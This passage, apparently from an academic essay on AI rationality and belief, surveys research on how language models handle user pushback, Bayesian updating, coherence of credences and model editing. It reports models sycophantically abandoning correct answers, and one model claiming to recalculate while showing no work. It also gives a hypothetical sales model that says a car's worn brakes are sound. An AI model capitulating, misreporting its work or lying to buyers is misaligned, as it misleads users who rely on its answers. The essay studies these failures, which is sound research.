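The kind of condition matters more than the ranking when deciding whom to blame. Fleig-Goldstein distinguishes constraints that excuse a failure, constraints that leave the agent blameworthy but forgivable, and constraints that show the agent was never competent. A driver who misses a speed sign because another car is dangerously overtaking her has an excuse. If she misses it because she is upset about work, she deserves a ticket but can keep her licence. If she repeatedly drives drunk, she should lose her licence. He thinks the category depends mainly on whether the agent could reasonably improve. Language models fail in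 ways that people don't, such as losing track of material in the middle of a long text, and he thinks people will have to decide afresh which of these failures to tolerate.

### Abandoning right answers and repairing wrong ones

Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to shift its answers towards the user's view. They have often measured it by counting the correct answers a model abandons when a user objects. A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score, so the more useful experiments also count the wrong answers the model corrects.

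*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports discouraging results for two small models, which changed 42 and 43 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones under pushback but repaired only 12.5 and 14 per cent of their wrong ones. The comparison is a little unfair, because a model that changes its answer has many wrong ones to choose from and only one right one. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) covers eight models from two families. Losses shrank relative to repairs as the models got larger, and the two rates were about equal in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The researchers had predicted that losses would exceed repairs at every size.

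How a model responds to being challenged can depend on how much it can write before its final answer, as well as on its size. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked four open models multiple-choice questions and responded to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model then wrote a reply of limited length before giving its final answer. When Alibaba's Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 tokens (words or parts of words), it abandoned 8.4 per cent of its right answers and corrected 12.3 per cent of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6 per cent and corrected 43.2 per cent.

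Whether this is an improvement overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is the proportion of first answers that were right, k the rate at which the model abandons right answers and c the rate at which it repairs wrong ones, its accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ak

With long replies, Qwen3-4B's first answers were correct 66% of the time (a = 0.66). It then corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its correct ones, so its accuracy rose by about 5.7 percentage points (0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136). With short replies, its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, a loss small enough to be chance. Counting only the abandoned answers would have made the longer replies look harmful.

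In Fleig-Goldstein's terms, Lee loosened a constraint and the model used the added freedom well. However, the model had given its first answer without writing any working. It might have corrected just as many answers if the user had politely asked it to work through the question, so the experiment doesn't show that the criticism caused the improvement.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) dealt with this problem by running every exchange twice, once with the user's objection and once with only the request to answer again. They tested eleven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Six of these were also given arithmetic problems about a short program that updates two counters for a number of rounds, and had to say which side of a threshold one counter ended up on.

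Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 included written working in 15 per cent of its replies when nobody objected. Under four of the six politely worded objections, it did so in 70 to 91 per cent, and at least 84 per cent of those replies ended with the right answer. The objections led the model to make an extra effort that is missing from the story about GPT-4. When a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. When the user expressed a mild doubt, the difference was 65 points.

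By contrast, Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones when faced with the same contrary opinion. Of its replies to objections that showed no working, 98 per cent changed the answer. In one exchange, it correctly traced a program through 54 rounds. After the user disagreed, it said it was recalculating, showed no calculation, and gave a wrong value.

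Results for one kind of objection do not predict results for another. Huang and Zhang also asked models for moral verdicts on 240 short stories, without assuming that any verdict was correct. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control when a user gave a contrary opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user expressed mild doubt. For Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 points for the opinion and 22 for the doubt. If a model counts as failing when an objection adds 20 points or more, GPT-5-mini fails on the opinion but not the doubt, and Haiku 4.5 does the reverse, so Fleig-Goldstein's rule cannot rank them. Objections also barely affected GPT-5-mini's answers to the arithmetic problems, so a model that is easily swayed on moral questions may be hard to sway on arithmetic.

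### Telling good reasons from bad ones

Asking a model "Are you sure?" gives it no reason to change its answer, though it may be a good reason to check. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, distinguished yielding to pressure alone from updating on evidence. When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked if the model was sure. When its first answer was wrong, the user supplied a note with evidence for the right one.

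On average over four sets of questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave in to pressure on 70.5 per cent of the questions it had got right, and used the evidence to correct 60.7 per cent of those it had got wrong. Qwen3-8B gave in far less often, on 17.1 per cent, and corrected 53.7 per cent. All four models in the experiment corrected fewer mistakes when the user presented the same note as her own opinion ("I think ...") than when she called it a reference note. This may be sensible, since a reference note is usually more reliable than a stranger's opinion. But the notes always pointed to the right answer, so a model that simply copied any note would have done perfectly. A proper test of whether models respond to reasons would also include irrelevant or false notes.

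In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had an exact standard for how much a reason should matter. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and measured its confidence by the probabilities it gave the two answers. They then told it what another model had answered and how often that model was right. They had invented this adviser, so they could set its answers and accuracy as they liked.

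If the model's confidence in its first answer is p, and an adviser who is right with probability r chooses the other answer, Bayes' rule says that its confidence should become

(1 − r)p / [(1 − r)p + r(1 − p)]

With p = 0.8 and r = 0.7, disagreement should lower the model's confidence by 17 percentage points, to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, and the model should keep its answer. When Gemma could not see its first answer, disagreement lowered its confidence on average about 2.6 times as much as it should have. A fall of that size would take its confidence from 0.8 to about 0.37, and it would change its answer. Agreement had almost exactly the right effect.

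The rule also implies that the model should switch only when p is less than r. With advisers who are right 50, 60 and 70 per cent of the time, it should therefore keep its answer once its confidence passes 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 respectively. Gemma still switched half the time at confidences of 0.77, 0.92 and 0.96. It gave better advisers more weight, as it should, but it often deferred even to the 50 per cent adviser, who is no better than chance on a question with two answers.

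When the model could see its first answer, opposing advice changed its choice 39 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer gave the model no new information about the city, so it had no reason to be more persistent. In a simple task about even numbers, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the model's correct answer with a wrong one. The model changed that answer 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.8 per cent for its real answers, so it was not merely copying what it saw. GPT-4o, a later relative of GPT-4, also gave opposing advice too much weight and stuck to answers it could see. GPT-4 could see its answer of 6 as well, so it may have held firm partly because of this bias and not only out of concern for the truth.

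### Where yielding and resistance come from

A model can also keep its answer because it was very sure of it, even if the objection affected it as much as it would any other model. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measures the model's initial confidence and the objection's effect separately. It defines the gap as the logarithm of the probability of the model's own answer divided by the probability of the suggested one. The push is how much the user's claim reduces that gap. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

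Suppose one model gives 6 a probability of 0.98 and 7 a probability of 0.01, while another gives them 0.8 and 0.1. The gap between the logarithms of the two probabilities is about 4.6 in the first model and 2.1 in the second. A claim that the answer is 7 that reduces both gaps by 3 would change only the second model's answer. GPT-4 may have differed from GPT-3 only in starting with a larger gap. That would not be a fault, since under Bayes' rule a given piece of evidence also shifts the logarithm of the odds by the same amount however sure someone was beforehand. But GPT-4 would then have learned more arithmetic without becoming better at judging objections.

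Yao and colleagues followed five families of open models through their training, testing 13 versions. The base models, which had only learned to predict text, already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to that of a stranger who is usually wrong. But the difference was small, and just mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had at least half the effect of the professor's endorsement. Much of what looks like respect for a source may therefore come from seeing the option's letter.

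When a user objected in conversation without giving a reason, the base models mostly kept their answers. Every version further trained to act as an assistant gave up more of them. Even on the 20 per cent of questions where they had been surest, the released assistants abandoned between 6 and 52 per cent of their correct answers. When the user named an alternative, most of the assistants gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as loosely held ones. Evidence should shift loosely held answers more easily, and Yao and colleagues call this behaviour compliance. The models had to answer with a single letter, so some might have done better with room to reason. Even so, the anecdote in which the older model yields and the newer one resists is a poor guide to how training generally affects resistance.

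Resistance may be a trained disposition. Fleig-Goldstein doesn't mind that in a dog and wouldn't mind it in a model, but training can easily produce the wrong kind of resistance. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 to keep its right answers under pressure, it gave in 33 points less often on one set of questions, but it also became about 50 points worse at correcting its mistakes when given good evidence. Training it to use evidence sometimes made it give in more. Training for both at once reduced the problem but did not remove it. After the first kind of training, the model would look more committed in the 3 + 3 test but would be worse at following the norm of changing one's mind on good evidence.

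### Streams, toasters and sofas

Fleig-Goldstein accepts that, on his account, even very simple systems can have commitments, though very weak ones. One example is a stream that finds another way downhill when someone blocks it with a rock. Another is a sufficiently smart toaster, which might fetch more bread when it ran out and order some online when the bread box was empty. He compares this to saying that a rock is sensitive to temperature, which is true, though an animal's senses can do much more. Commitments this weak do not make a system responsible, and he doubts that there is a sharp line in nature where commitments begin.

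It is consistent to accept that a stream has a commitment, but then having a commitment no longer implies that a breach is the agent's own error, which was the reason for looking for commitments in the first place. A stream that ends in a puddle has not made a mistake. Fleig-Goldstein replies that commitments to norms of rationality or ethics are stronger and belong to psychology. But in his tests the experimenter chooses the goal, and the same behaviour can fit several goals. A stream's behaviour fits the goal of reaching the sea and also the goal of going downhill wherever that leads. GPT-4's answer fits the goals of telling the truth, of agreeing with what it said before and of ignoring users. This problem is related to Kripke's, and passing one test does not remove it. Researchers have to create cases where the goals would lead to different behaviour, such as a wrong first answer followed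 by a good correction.

Engineers might ask what meta-reflection adds to robustness, their usual term for performing well under many different conditions. Fleig-Goldstein answers that the concept of robustness doesn't distinguish between kinds of change. If someone has promised not to watch the next episode of a series without her partner, more temptation tests her commitment, but changing the colour of her sofa doesn't. Staying vegan after moving from Portland to Berlin is no achievement if both cities are equally good for vegans.

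This distinction is useful for people because everyone knows roughly what makes promises hard to keep. It is less clear for language models. Huang and Zhang found that asking for a yes or no instead of a free reply changed how the models ranked, and that pressure pushed many of them towards "no" however the question was worded. The format of the question looks as irrelevant as the sofa, yet it affects performance, so by Fleig-Goldstein's definition it can be a constraint. Researchers can find out which changes affect a particular model only by trying many of them, as robustness tests already do. His account helps more afterwards, when they have to decide what to conclude about the model from a failure.

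### Apologies

An agent with a commitment should own up to its failures, but a system could have the full capacity for meta-reflection and never do so. Fleig-Goldstein admits that language models are bad at owning up. Some respond to a serious complaint with "That's an excellent observation". He thinks that changed behaviour is better evidence than words, and that a system needs meta-reflection to distinguish a mistake that calls for an apology from a new point in a discussion.

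He seems to be right about the words. One of Lee's models, OLMo-2 7B, began 80 per cent of its replies to "Are you sure?" with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize". Yet with full replies it abandoned only about 20 per cent of its right answers. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that agreeable phrases often obscure a model's correction of a user's false claim. So a model's apology may have little to do with whether it has changed its answer or should change it.

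Bilgrami's requirement was mainly about trying to do better, not about apologising. Fleig-Goldstein describes image generators that were asked for a room with no elephant, drew an elephant, apologised when the user complained, and drew another. He doesn't count one such error against a system, but he thinks that repeating it after every correction reveals a severe limit on its capacity. The experiments with objections end when the model has answered the same question again, so they don't show whether a model that corrects a sum after a complaint will do the next sum of that kind more carefully. Researchers could find out by adding another such sum to the conversation.

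### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. Its programmers thought of the replies in advance, and the machine only looks them up. It would pass any conversational test, yet Block thought it obviously had no intelligence.

Such a machine would keep its answer of 6 if a user simply said it was wrong, but would change it for a user who was working in base five. It would print pages of recalculation wherever a careful person would write them. A researcher who could only type messages to it would find every sign of meta-reflection.

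Fleig-Goldstein has a better reply to this than most people who rely on behaviour, because his tests allow researchers to interfere with the machine itself. If they delete a tenth of the table, the machine will have no replies for the conversations those entries covered. It cannot switch to a method that needs fewer resources, because it only looks up stored replies. But this argument works only if researchers actually intervene inside the machine, and the evidence about commercial language models comes almost entirely from typed messages. He also claims that observing meta-reflection entails that a commitment exists, rather than merely supporting that conclusion. Even if the entailment holds, researchers must first establish that they observed a change of strategy and not a stored imitation of one, which takes an ordinary, fallible inference about what goes on inside the machine.

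Nobody could build Block's full table because there are far too many possible conversations, but a model could easily have memorised a small part of it. People have discussed 3 + 3 and similar tricks online, and a model trained on those discussions could learn how to reply to that challenge. Memorisation is less likely with new problems, which is one reason to prefer Huang and Zhang's counters to a famous sum. In one experiment, they also replaced Sonnet 4.6's earlier reply with a complete derivation that was either correct or contained a planted error. In response to two different expressions of doubt, the model abandoned the correct derivations in 6 and 4 per cent of its replies and corrected the faulty ones in 57 and 38 per cent. General stubbornness or deference doesn't easily explain this difference. However, the model corrected wrong answers less often when they came with a faulty derivation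 than when they were merely asserted, so it also gave some weight to bad arguments because they were written out.

Even if Fleig-Goldstein is right that researchers cannot yet read beliefs from a network's internal states, they can still test the simpler question of whether the same internal process makes a model abandon right answers and repair wrong ones. Lee trained a simple classifier on the internal states of models that had given wrong answers, to predict which answers they would repair. The classifier also helped predict which right answers the models would abandon when replies were short, but not when they were long. With short replies, the models seem to have had something like a single tendency to change their answers. When Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity so that it stopped abandoning right answers, it also stopped repairing nearly all its wrong ones.

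Ma and colleagues likewise found that the parts of a network involved in yielding to pressure overlapped a good deal with those involved in using evidence. These findings help answer whether a model responds to reasons, though not whether it has beliefs. A model with one general readiness to change its answer is not assessing objections, even if it happens to keep the right answer in a particular case.

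### Learning from people who argue

Sonnet 4.6 is better evidence than GPT-4 that general-purpose learning can produce something like a commitment to rational norms, because it checked its answers when they were challenged and mostly ended up with the correct ones. The further claim that this needs no specialised machinery faces the same problem here as in the four-card task, which is that language models learn from human writing.

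The writing that language models learn from contains teachers correcting sums, scientists answering critics and people admitting they were wrong. If Mercier and Sperber are right, the people who wrote it had a specialised mechanism for producing and judging reasons. A model that learned to predict their words could pick up the results of that mechanism without having anything like it. The model's success would not show that the writers didn't need the mechanism.

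The base models that Yao and colleagues tested may be an example. Without any training as assistants, they trusted professors a little more than unreliable strangers, most likely because people do and their writing reflects it. The models did not have to learn which sources were usually right by trusting many of them and comparing the results.

A standard that a model copied could still be its own, since people can also be committed to standards they learned from others. How a learner uses the standard afterwards matters more than where the standard came from, for example whether the learner applies it to cases unlike those it learned from and to its own earlier answers.

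Learning from text can show that a system does not need to inherit specialised machinery to acquire a norm from others who follow it, but not that such norms could have first arisen among creatures without that machinery. Fleig-Goldstein needs only the first, more modest conclusion for his claim about GPT-4. An argument against evolved faculties in people would need the second, because people's ancestors had no earlier civilisation's writing to learn from.

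Even the modest conclusion leaves open what training produces inside the model. A language model may develop dedicated circuits, as the network that learned modular addition did, perhaps ones that only check arguments or handle disagreement. No language model has an evolved faculty, but showing that one has no specialised machinery would require examining it.

### Whether pre-training resembles evolution

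Fleig-Goldstein tests only how a finished model responds to what users type. He leaves out pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. He compares this to testing an adult's commitments by changing her present circumstances without changing her upbringing or the evolution of her species. He suggests that pre-training is arguably like both upbringing and evolution.

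If pre-training resembles evolution, his conclusion gets weaker. A finished model would start with whatever pre-training had put into it, as a baby starts with whatever natural selection has put into her. GPT-4's resistance to false corrections might then correspond to an inherited faculty, and the example would no longer be evidence that learning can replace one. This problem would remain even if gradient descent is general-purpose, because natural selection is general-purpose too. It works the same way on eyes, livers and behaviour, but what it produces is often highly specialised.

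If training resembles an upbringing, the conclusion is safer, and there are good reasons to prefer this comparison. Natural selection changes genes, which help each animal build a new brain. Gradient descent directly adjusts the connections that the finished model will use, as experience adjusts those in a brain. Pre-training also teaches a model particular facts, such as the latitude of a city, that no animal could inherit. Most importantly, a language model learns from examples of reasoning, because it reads an enormous number of arguments and corrections. Natural selection could favour ancestors who reasoned well, but it didn't provide them with such examples.

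No child has an upbringing like that either. She hears far fewer words, and she can count real objects to check whether three and three make seven. Pre-training provides some of what people get from evolution and some of what they get from parents and teachers, and we can't tell from the finished model's behaviour which parts of a person's education pre-training stands in for. The versions that Yao and colleagues tested at least let us separate the effects of text prediction from those of later training. In those models, a slight preference for reliable sources came from text prediction, and the habit of giving in to an objection came mainly from the training that turned them into assistants.

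## A language model tested for coherent beliefs

Text prediction and later training may also differ in whether they can give a model beliefs. On Millar's account, a learner with beliefs already has commitments, so this difference could affect whether a model has commitments as well as how easily it gives in to users. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, but that further training for truthfulness can give it some. They focus on coherence norms, which are requirements on how beliefs or degrees of belief fit together, the simplest being consistency.

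A system is arational if no norm of rationality applies to it, as with a toaster, and irrational if it breaks a norm that does apply, as a person with contradictory beliefs breaks the norm of consistency. A language model that puts Paris in France in one conversation and in Belgium in the next might be either. An encyclopedia with conflicting entries contains a mistake, but nobody would call it irrational. We need to know whether a model's answers express beliefs before we can call its contradictions irrational.

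### What makes a state a belief

Hofweber and colleagues argue that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, and that a state without this standard is not a belief. Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, but the snow has no beliefs about them. A state can also represent the world without being a belief. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant represents herself as head chef, and her imagining is not defective if she isn't one. If she believes it, her belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it makes her more confident in the kitchen.

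Pre-training adjusts a model until its probabilities for the next word match its training text, so an internal state works as it should if it helps produce that match. The model may well develop a picture of the world in the process, because people write about the world. But if most of the text claimed that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a state that represented the wall as visible would be false and still do what the training required. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that none of a pre-trained model's states are beliefs.

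Later training rewards the answers that raters prefer. If they prefer true answers, training selects internal states partly because they help to produce true answers, so truth becomes part of those states' function. Connecting the model to a camera, or pre-training it on text people chose for its truth, might have the same effect. Text that just happened to be true would not, since a thing's function depends on what it is supposed to do.

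The argument is weakest where it moves from what training rewards to what an internal state is for. As Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, raters can only reward what they believe to be true. One internal state might track whether a claim is true, and another might track whether a typical rater would accept it. Both lead to the same reward when the raters are right, but the second leads to more when the raters share a mistake. Ratings therefore select for acceptable claims at least as strongly as for true ones.

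If this meant that models have no beliefs, people might have none either. Natural selection favored human ancestors for leaving descendants, not for believing truths. Yet a false belief is still defective in a person. Millière and Buckner's explanation for the frog plausibly applies here too. Evolution selected certain states for tracking the truth, so tracking the truth is their function. But the same explanation might work for a pre-trained model whose states help it predict text by representing the world accurately. Hofweber and colleagues reject this because truth is then only a means of predicting text, but in natural selection truth was also only a means of leaving descendants.

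So the kind of reward is probably a less reliable guide than they suggest. Having truth as a standard isn't enough for belief either, because a belief also has to guide what its owner goes on to say or do. Lexicographers choose a dictionary's entries for their truth, but the dictionary has no beliefs.

### Credence and the sure loss

People believe some things more strongly than others. Philosophers call the strength of a belief its credence and measure it from 0 to 1. Language models produce plenty of probabilities, but these concern which word comes next, not whether a claim is true. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two by considering how the model would reply to "Is it the case that p?" They add up the probabilities of all the replies that agree, such as "yes" and "sure", and call the total as(p). The total for replies that disagree is ds(p). The model's credence in p is then

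cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose the model is asked whether it will rain tomorrow. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, "no" 0.2, and other replies, such as a remark that it cannot predict the weather, 0.2. Its credence in rain is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. The calculation leaves out the other replies because they don't show whether the model expects rain.

Now suppose the model's credence that it will *not* rain, measured by a separate question, is 0.5. The two credences add up to 1.25, but the rules of probability require credences in a claim and its negation to add up to 1. A bettor who treated these credences as fair prices would pay €0.75 for a ticket worth €1 if it rains and €0.50 for a ticket worth €1 if it doesn't. Exactly one of the tickets will pay out, so she would lose €0.25 whatever the weather.

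Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and often use it to argue that credences should obey the rules of probability. But a model that never bets can't lose money, and Hofweber and colleagues rely on a different argument, based on accuracy. A standard measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, squares the difference between each credence and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false) and adds up the results. With credences of 0.75 and 0.5, the score is 0.3125 if it rains and 0.8125 if it doesn't. Lowering both credences by 0.125, to 0.625 and 0.375, makes them add up to 1 and reduces the scores to about 0.281 and 0.781, so the new credences are more accurate whether or not it rains.

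James Joyce proved in 1998 that if credences break the rules of probability, some other set of credences is more accurate however the world turns out, while credences that obey the rules have no such rival. Anyone who aims at the truth therefore has a reason to be coherent. But coherent credences can still be badly wrong. For example, someone who is 99 per cent sure that the moon is made of cheese, and 1 per cent sure that it isn't, is coherent.

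This way of measuring credence fails for a model with aims other than truth. Hofweber and colleagues accept that it would not work for a model that could lie. Suppose a company trains a model to sell used cars, and when a buyer asks if the brakes are sound, the model gives "yes" 0.95 and "no" 0.05, although its internal states represent the brakes as worn. The formula assigns it a credence of 0.95 that the brakes are sound. If it also denies that the brakes are worn, its measured credences may be coherent. An aim of pleasing users would also distort the measure. If a model were inclined to say "yes" to everything, the formula would assign it a high credence in both rain and no rain, even if it had no conflicting beliefs about the weather. This worry is realistic because some models readily accept false corrections.

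### Editing a single fact

Contradictions in a commercial model's answers are hard to interpret because its training text also contradicts itself. The model might be breaking the norm of consistency or accurately reproducing that text. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, had more control over the training text because they generated it themselves.

The researchers used people, places and other things from the public database Wikidata to generate 204 million tokens of simple sentences about an imaginary world. Some facts made others more likely. For example, where someone had studied affected what job she probably had. The researchers trained a small model with 83 million parameters on these sentences alone, and it memorised more than 90 per cent of the 100,000 facts. They also calculated exactly what an ideal reasoner using Bayes' rule would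 believe after seeing the same sentences.

They then edited the model, adjusting its internal numbers until it completed one sentence differently. One edit changed the university of a woman called Grace Stone Coates to San Salvador University. In the imaginary world, this should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new university but did not change the occupation. It did not even accept a sentence stating that the new fact was true.

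Among the 5,000 test cases, Hase and colleagues looked separately at those in which an edit should have changed the answer to a second question. The model got the edited sentence right every time, but it answered the second question correctly in only 1 per cent of these cases. It was also incoherent before the edits. On a measure of how far its probabilities for a sentence and its negation departed from the rules of probability, where 0 is perfect, it scored 0.22 before the edits and 0.23 afterwards.

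Hase and colleagues point out that a larger model might do better. Theirs could memorise sentences containing "not" but never seems to have learned what the word meant. An edit also differs from evidence. If a surgeon secretly altered a woman's memory of where she had studied, the conflict with her other memories would not be her mistake. Hofweber and colleagues similarly think that norms for revising beliefs do not apply to an edit, which is done to the model, but that coherence norms apply to whatever state the model ends up in.

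By their own argument, however, even coherence norms may not apply to this model. It had only learned to predict text, so it was arational, and its incoherence violated a norm no more than the encyclopedia's did. They also report that the model's probabilities reflected how incoherent its training text was. They take this as a sign that rational norms have some effect on models, but a system that only copied its training text would show the same pattern.

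General-purpose learning seems able to produce coherence itself. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, also trained models on artificial text and found them inconsistent. When the models trained further on text they had generated themselves, their degrees of belief gradually became more coherent. Because this text came from the models, they could become more coherent without learning new facts about the world.

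### GPT-5 and the 2020 election

A large commercial model does much better than people on some tests of coherence. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the same 78 questions that American adults had answered shortly before the 2020 presidential election. The questions were about how likely various outcomes were, such as Biden winning Ohio, or winning both Ohio and Missouri. The model answered with numbers from 0 to 100. It went through the questions 553 times, each time told to answer as someone with the age, gender, education and home state of one of those adults.

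The probabilities of a Trump win and a Biden win in the same state should add up to 1. People's totals were off by 0.248 on average, almost exactly as much as the model's in the rain example, while GPT-5's were off by 0.00004. Two things also can't be more likely together than either is alone. People broke this rule in 58.5 per cent of their judgments about such pairs, and GPT-5 broke it in 18.8 per cent. People often rated a pair as more likely than *both* of its parts, which GPT-5 almost never did.

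GPT-5's two results may differ partly because of what its prompt included. To imitate human memory, the researchers gave it only the original instructions and its last seven questions and answers. The six questions about single states came first. If the model had given Trump 55 in Ohio, that answer was still in the prompt when it was asked about Biden, so it could reply 45. By the time it reached most of the questions about pairs, the prompt no longer included its answers about single states.

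Checking earlier answers is a sensible way to stay coherent, and people do it with pencil and paper, but it does not require settled credences that the answers express. GPT-5's near-perfect sums are therefore better evidence that it can apply a rule of probability than that it has degrees of belief that obey the rule.

### Learning to update from a teacher

Someone can also have coherent credences and ignore new evidence. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how models learn from evidence in a game about booking flights. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommended one of three flights to a simulated user, then learned which one the user wanted. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each user had one of 624 possible sets of preferences, which the assistant had to infer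 from the user's choices.

The ideal assistant begins by treating all 624 as equally likely. If the user chooses a four-hour flight for $750 over a ten-hour flight for $100, the assistant rules out everyone who would have taken the cheaper flight and divides the probability equally among the rest. On new sets of flights, it was right 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five, compared with a third of the time for guessing.

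Most language models hardly improved as they learned more about the user. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45 to 51 per cent and the much smaller Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37. People who played the assistant rose from 39 to 47 per cent.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models to imitate the ideal assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes. Gemma's accuracy after five rounds rose from 37 to 76 per cent. When they trained it on the user's actual choices instead, it reached only 61 per cent. The ideal assistant is often wrong, but its recommendations work better as training data because they reflect the evidence available so far. After one round, nobody can know which flight the user will choose next, so training on the user's actual choices pushes a model towards guesses that its evidence does not support.

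The models also improved at tasks that did not involve flights. Without any further training, Gemma recommended hotels with 66 per cent accuracy, compared with 37 per cent for the original model. In an online shop with real product descriptions, its accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the original. Nobody had built an ideal assistant for the shop, because shoppers' possible preferences are too varied to list. But all these tasks involve inferring what someone wants from her choices, so better performance at them does not show that a model would revise its beliefs about history or medicine more rationally.

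In experiments with 500 real people as users, the original models made good recommendations almost immediately, apparently because most people like cheap flights. But they did not get better over the five rounds, which suggests they were not learning about the particular person. The models trained to imitate the ideal assistant did get better over the rounds.

### Whether the model uses what it represents

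A model could imitate good updating without representing anyone's preferences. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* by examining the internals of the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained. They compared two versions of Gemma. The one that had imitated the ideal assistant agreed with that assistant's recommendations 84 per cent of the time, and the one that had learned from users' actual choices agreed with them 69 per cent of the time.

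Tsvilodub and colleagues first trained simple classifiers to read the ideal assistant's beliefs about the user from each model's internal activity. The classifiers worked for both versions, but better for the imitator. Because a model's activity might contain this information without affecting its answers, they altered the activity to resemble the pattern for a particular preference, such as a liking for low prices. They checked whether the model's recommendation changed when the new preference required it to, and otherwise stayed the same. The imitator scored 0.77 on this test, while the other version scored 0.52, which is close to chance. Using a random pattern instead had almost no effect on the imitator's answers.

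They also had an ordinary program calculate the best flight from the beliefs that the classifiers had found. Using the imitator's beliefs, the program scored 86 per cent, barely better than the imitator itself. Using the other version's beliefs, it scored 78 per cent, 9 points more than that model, which therefore had information about the user that it did not use. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the imitator uses its beliefs about as well as it can but is not a genuine Bayesian decision maker, because its beliefs are imperfect and only partly control what it recommends.

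These results are a problem for the claim that rewarding truth turns internal states into beliefs. The version trained on users' actual choices learned from the truth, while the imitator learned from guesses that were often false. Yet the imitator's states behave more like beliefs, because they guide what it does. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that guiding behaviour and having truth as a standard are separate requirements. If so, neither version clearly meets both.

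*Everything Is Prediction* notes that ordinary language models' predictions often depend on the order in which they see examples, even when the order should make no difference. By contrast, the imitator's accuracy did not change significantly when Tsvilodub and colleagues shuffled the earlier rounds.

The training method was general-purpose, and it does not seem to have produced a separate compartment for beliefs. Altering the model at a single point had no effect, so the researchers had to change its activity across several layers and dozens of tokens. The model may have acquired something functionally specific and domain general, in Margolis and Laurence's terms, which performs one kind of inference on flights, hotels and shirts. But Tsvilodub and colleagues studied only flights, so the model may handle hotels and shirts differently.

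### Beliefs, desires and other explanations

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a model that learned from lists of moves in the board game Othello without being given the rules or shown a board. Classifiers predicted from its internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

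Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about beliefs and desires, which on nearly every theory also involve dispositions to act. A model that really wanted something would pursue it fairly consistently across situations, and its answers would make sense as steps towards it. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further and argue that models' ability to answer questions and make suggestions shows that they have beliefs and desires.

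If Othello-GPT represents a white square as black, it is likely to predict illegal moves, so a false representation is already a fault by the standard of prediction. Hofweber and colleagues could agree that the model represents the board and still deny that it has beliefs about the board, on the grounds that it only learned to predict moves, but that distinction seems strained here.

Other philosophers would first ask whether belief is the right explanation for a particular behaviour. In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) compare odd behaviour in language models to practices that puzzle social scientists in other cultures. An observer who misunderstands what people are doing can be too quick to call it irrational. Browning and Theunissen argue that methods from the social sciences can help determine when a model's behaviour is irrational and when a non-rational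 explanation is better.

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* provides a good candidate for a non-rational explanation. The rot-13 cipher replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along in the alphabet, so a coded message has exactly one correct solution. How common that solution is in ordinary writing should make no difference, but it affects models' answers. A model might decode a sentence about a cat on a pew as one about a cat on a mat because the familiar phrase is more probable. It would be misleading to say that the model had weighed the evidence and come to believe that the sentence was about a mat.

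People make mistakes like this too. A proofreader may read "the the" as "the" because she expects only one, but that doesn't show she has no beliefs about the page. So a non-rational explanation of one error doesn't settle whether the model has beliefs about other things. The edited fact about Grace Stone Coates looks like a stored string of words, because it had almost no effect on anything else the model produced. The flight assistant's estimate of what a user likes is a better candidate for a belief, because it changes with evidence and affects what the model recommends.

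Bilgrami requires more for commitment than belief in this sense. A researcher could show a model its credences of 0.75 and 0.5 and let it revise them. The model could easily make the numbers add up, so it would be more informative to see whether it went back to the evidence about the weather to decide which number to change.

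## Systems whose norms conflict or go unwatched

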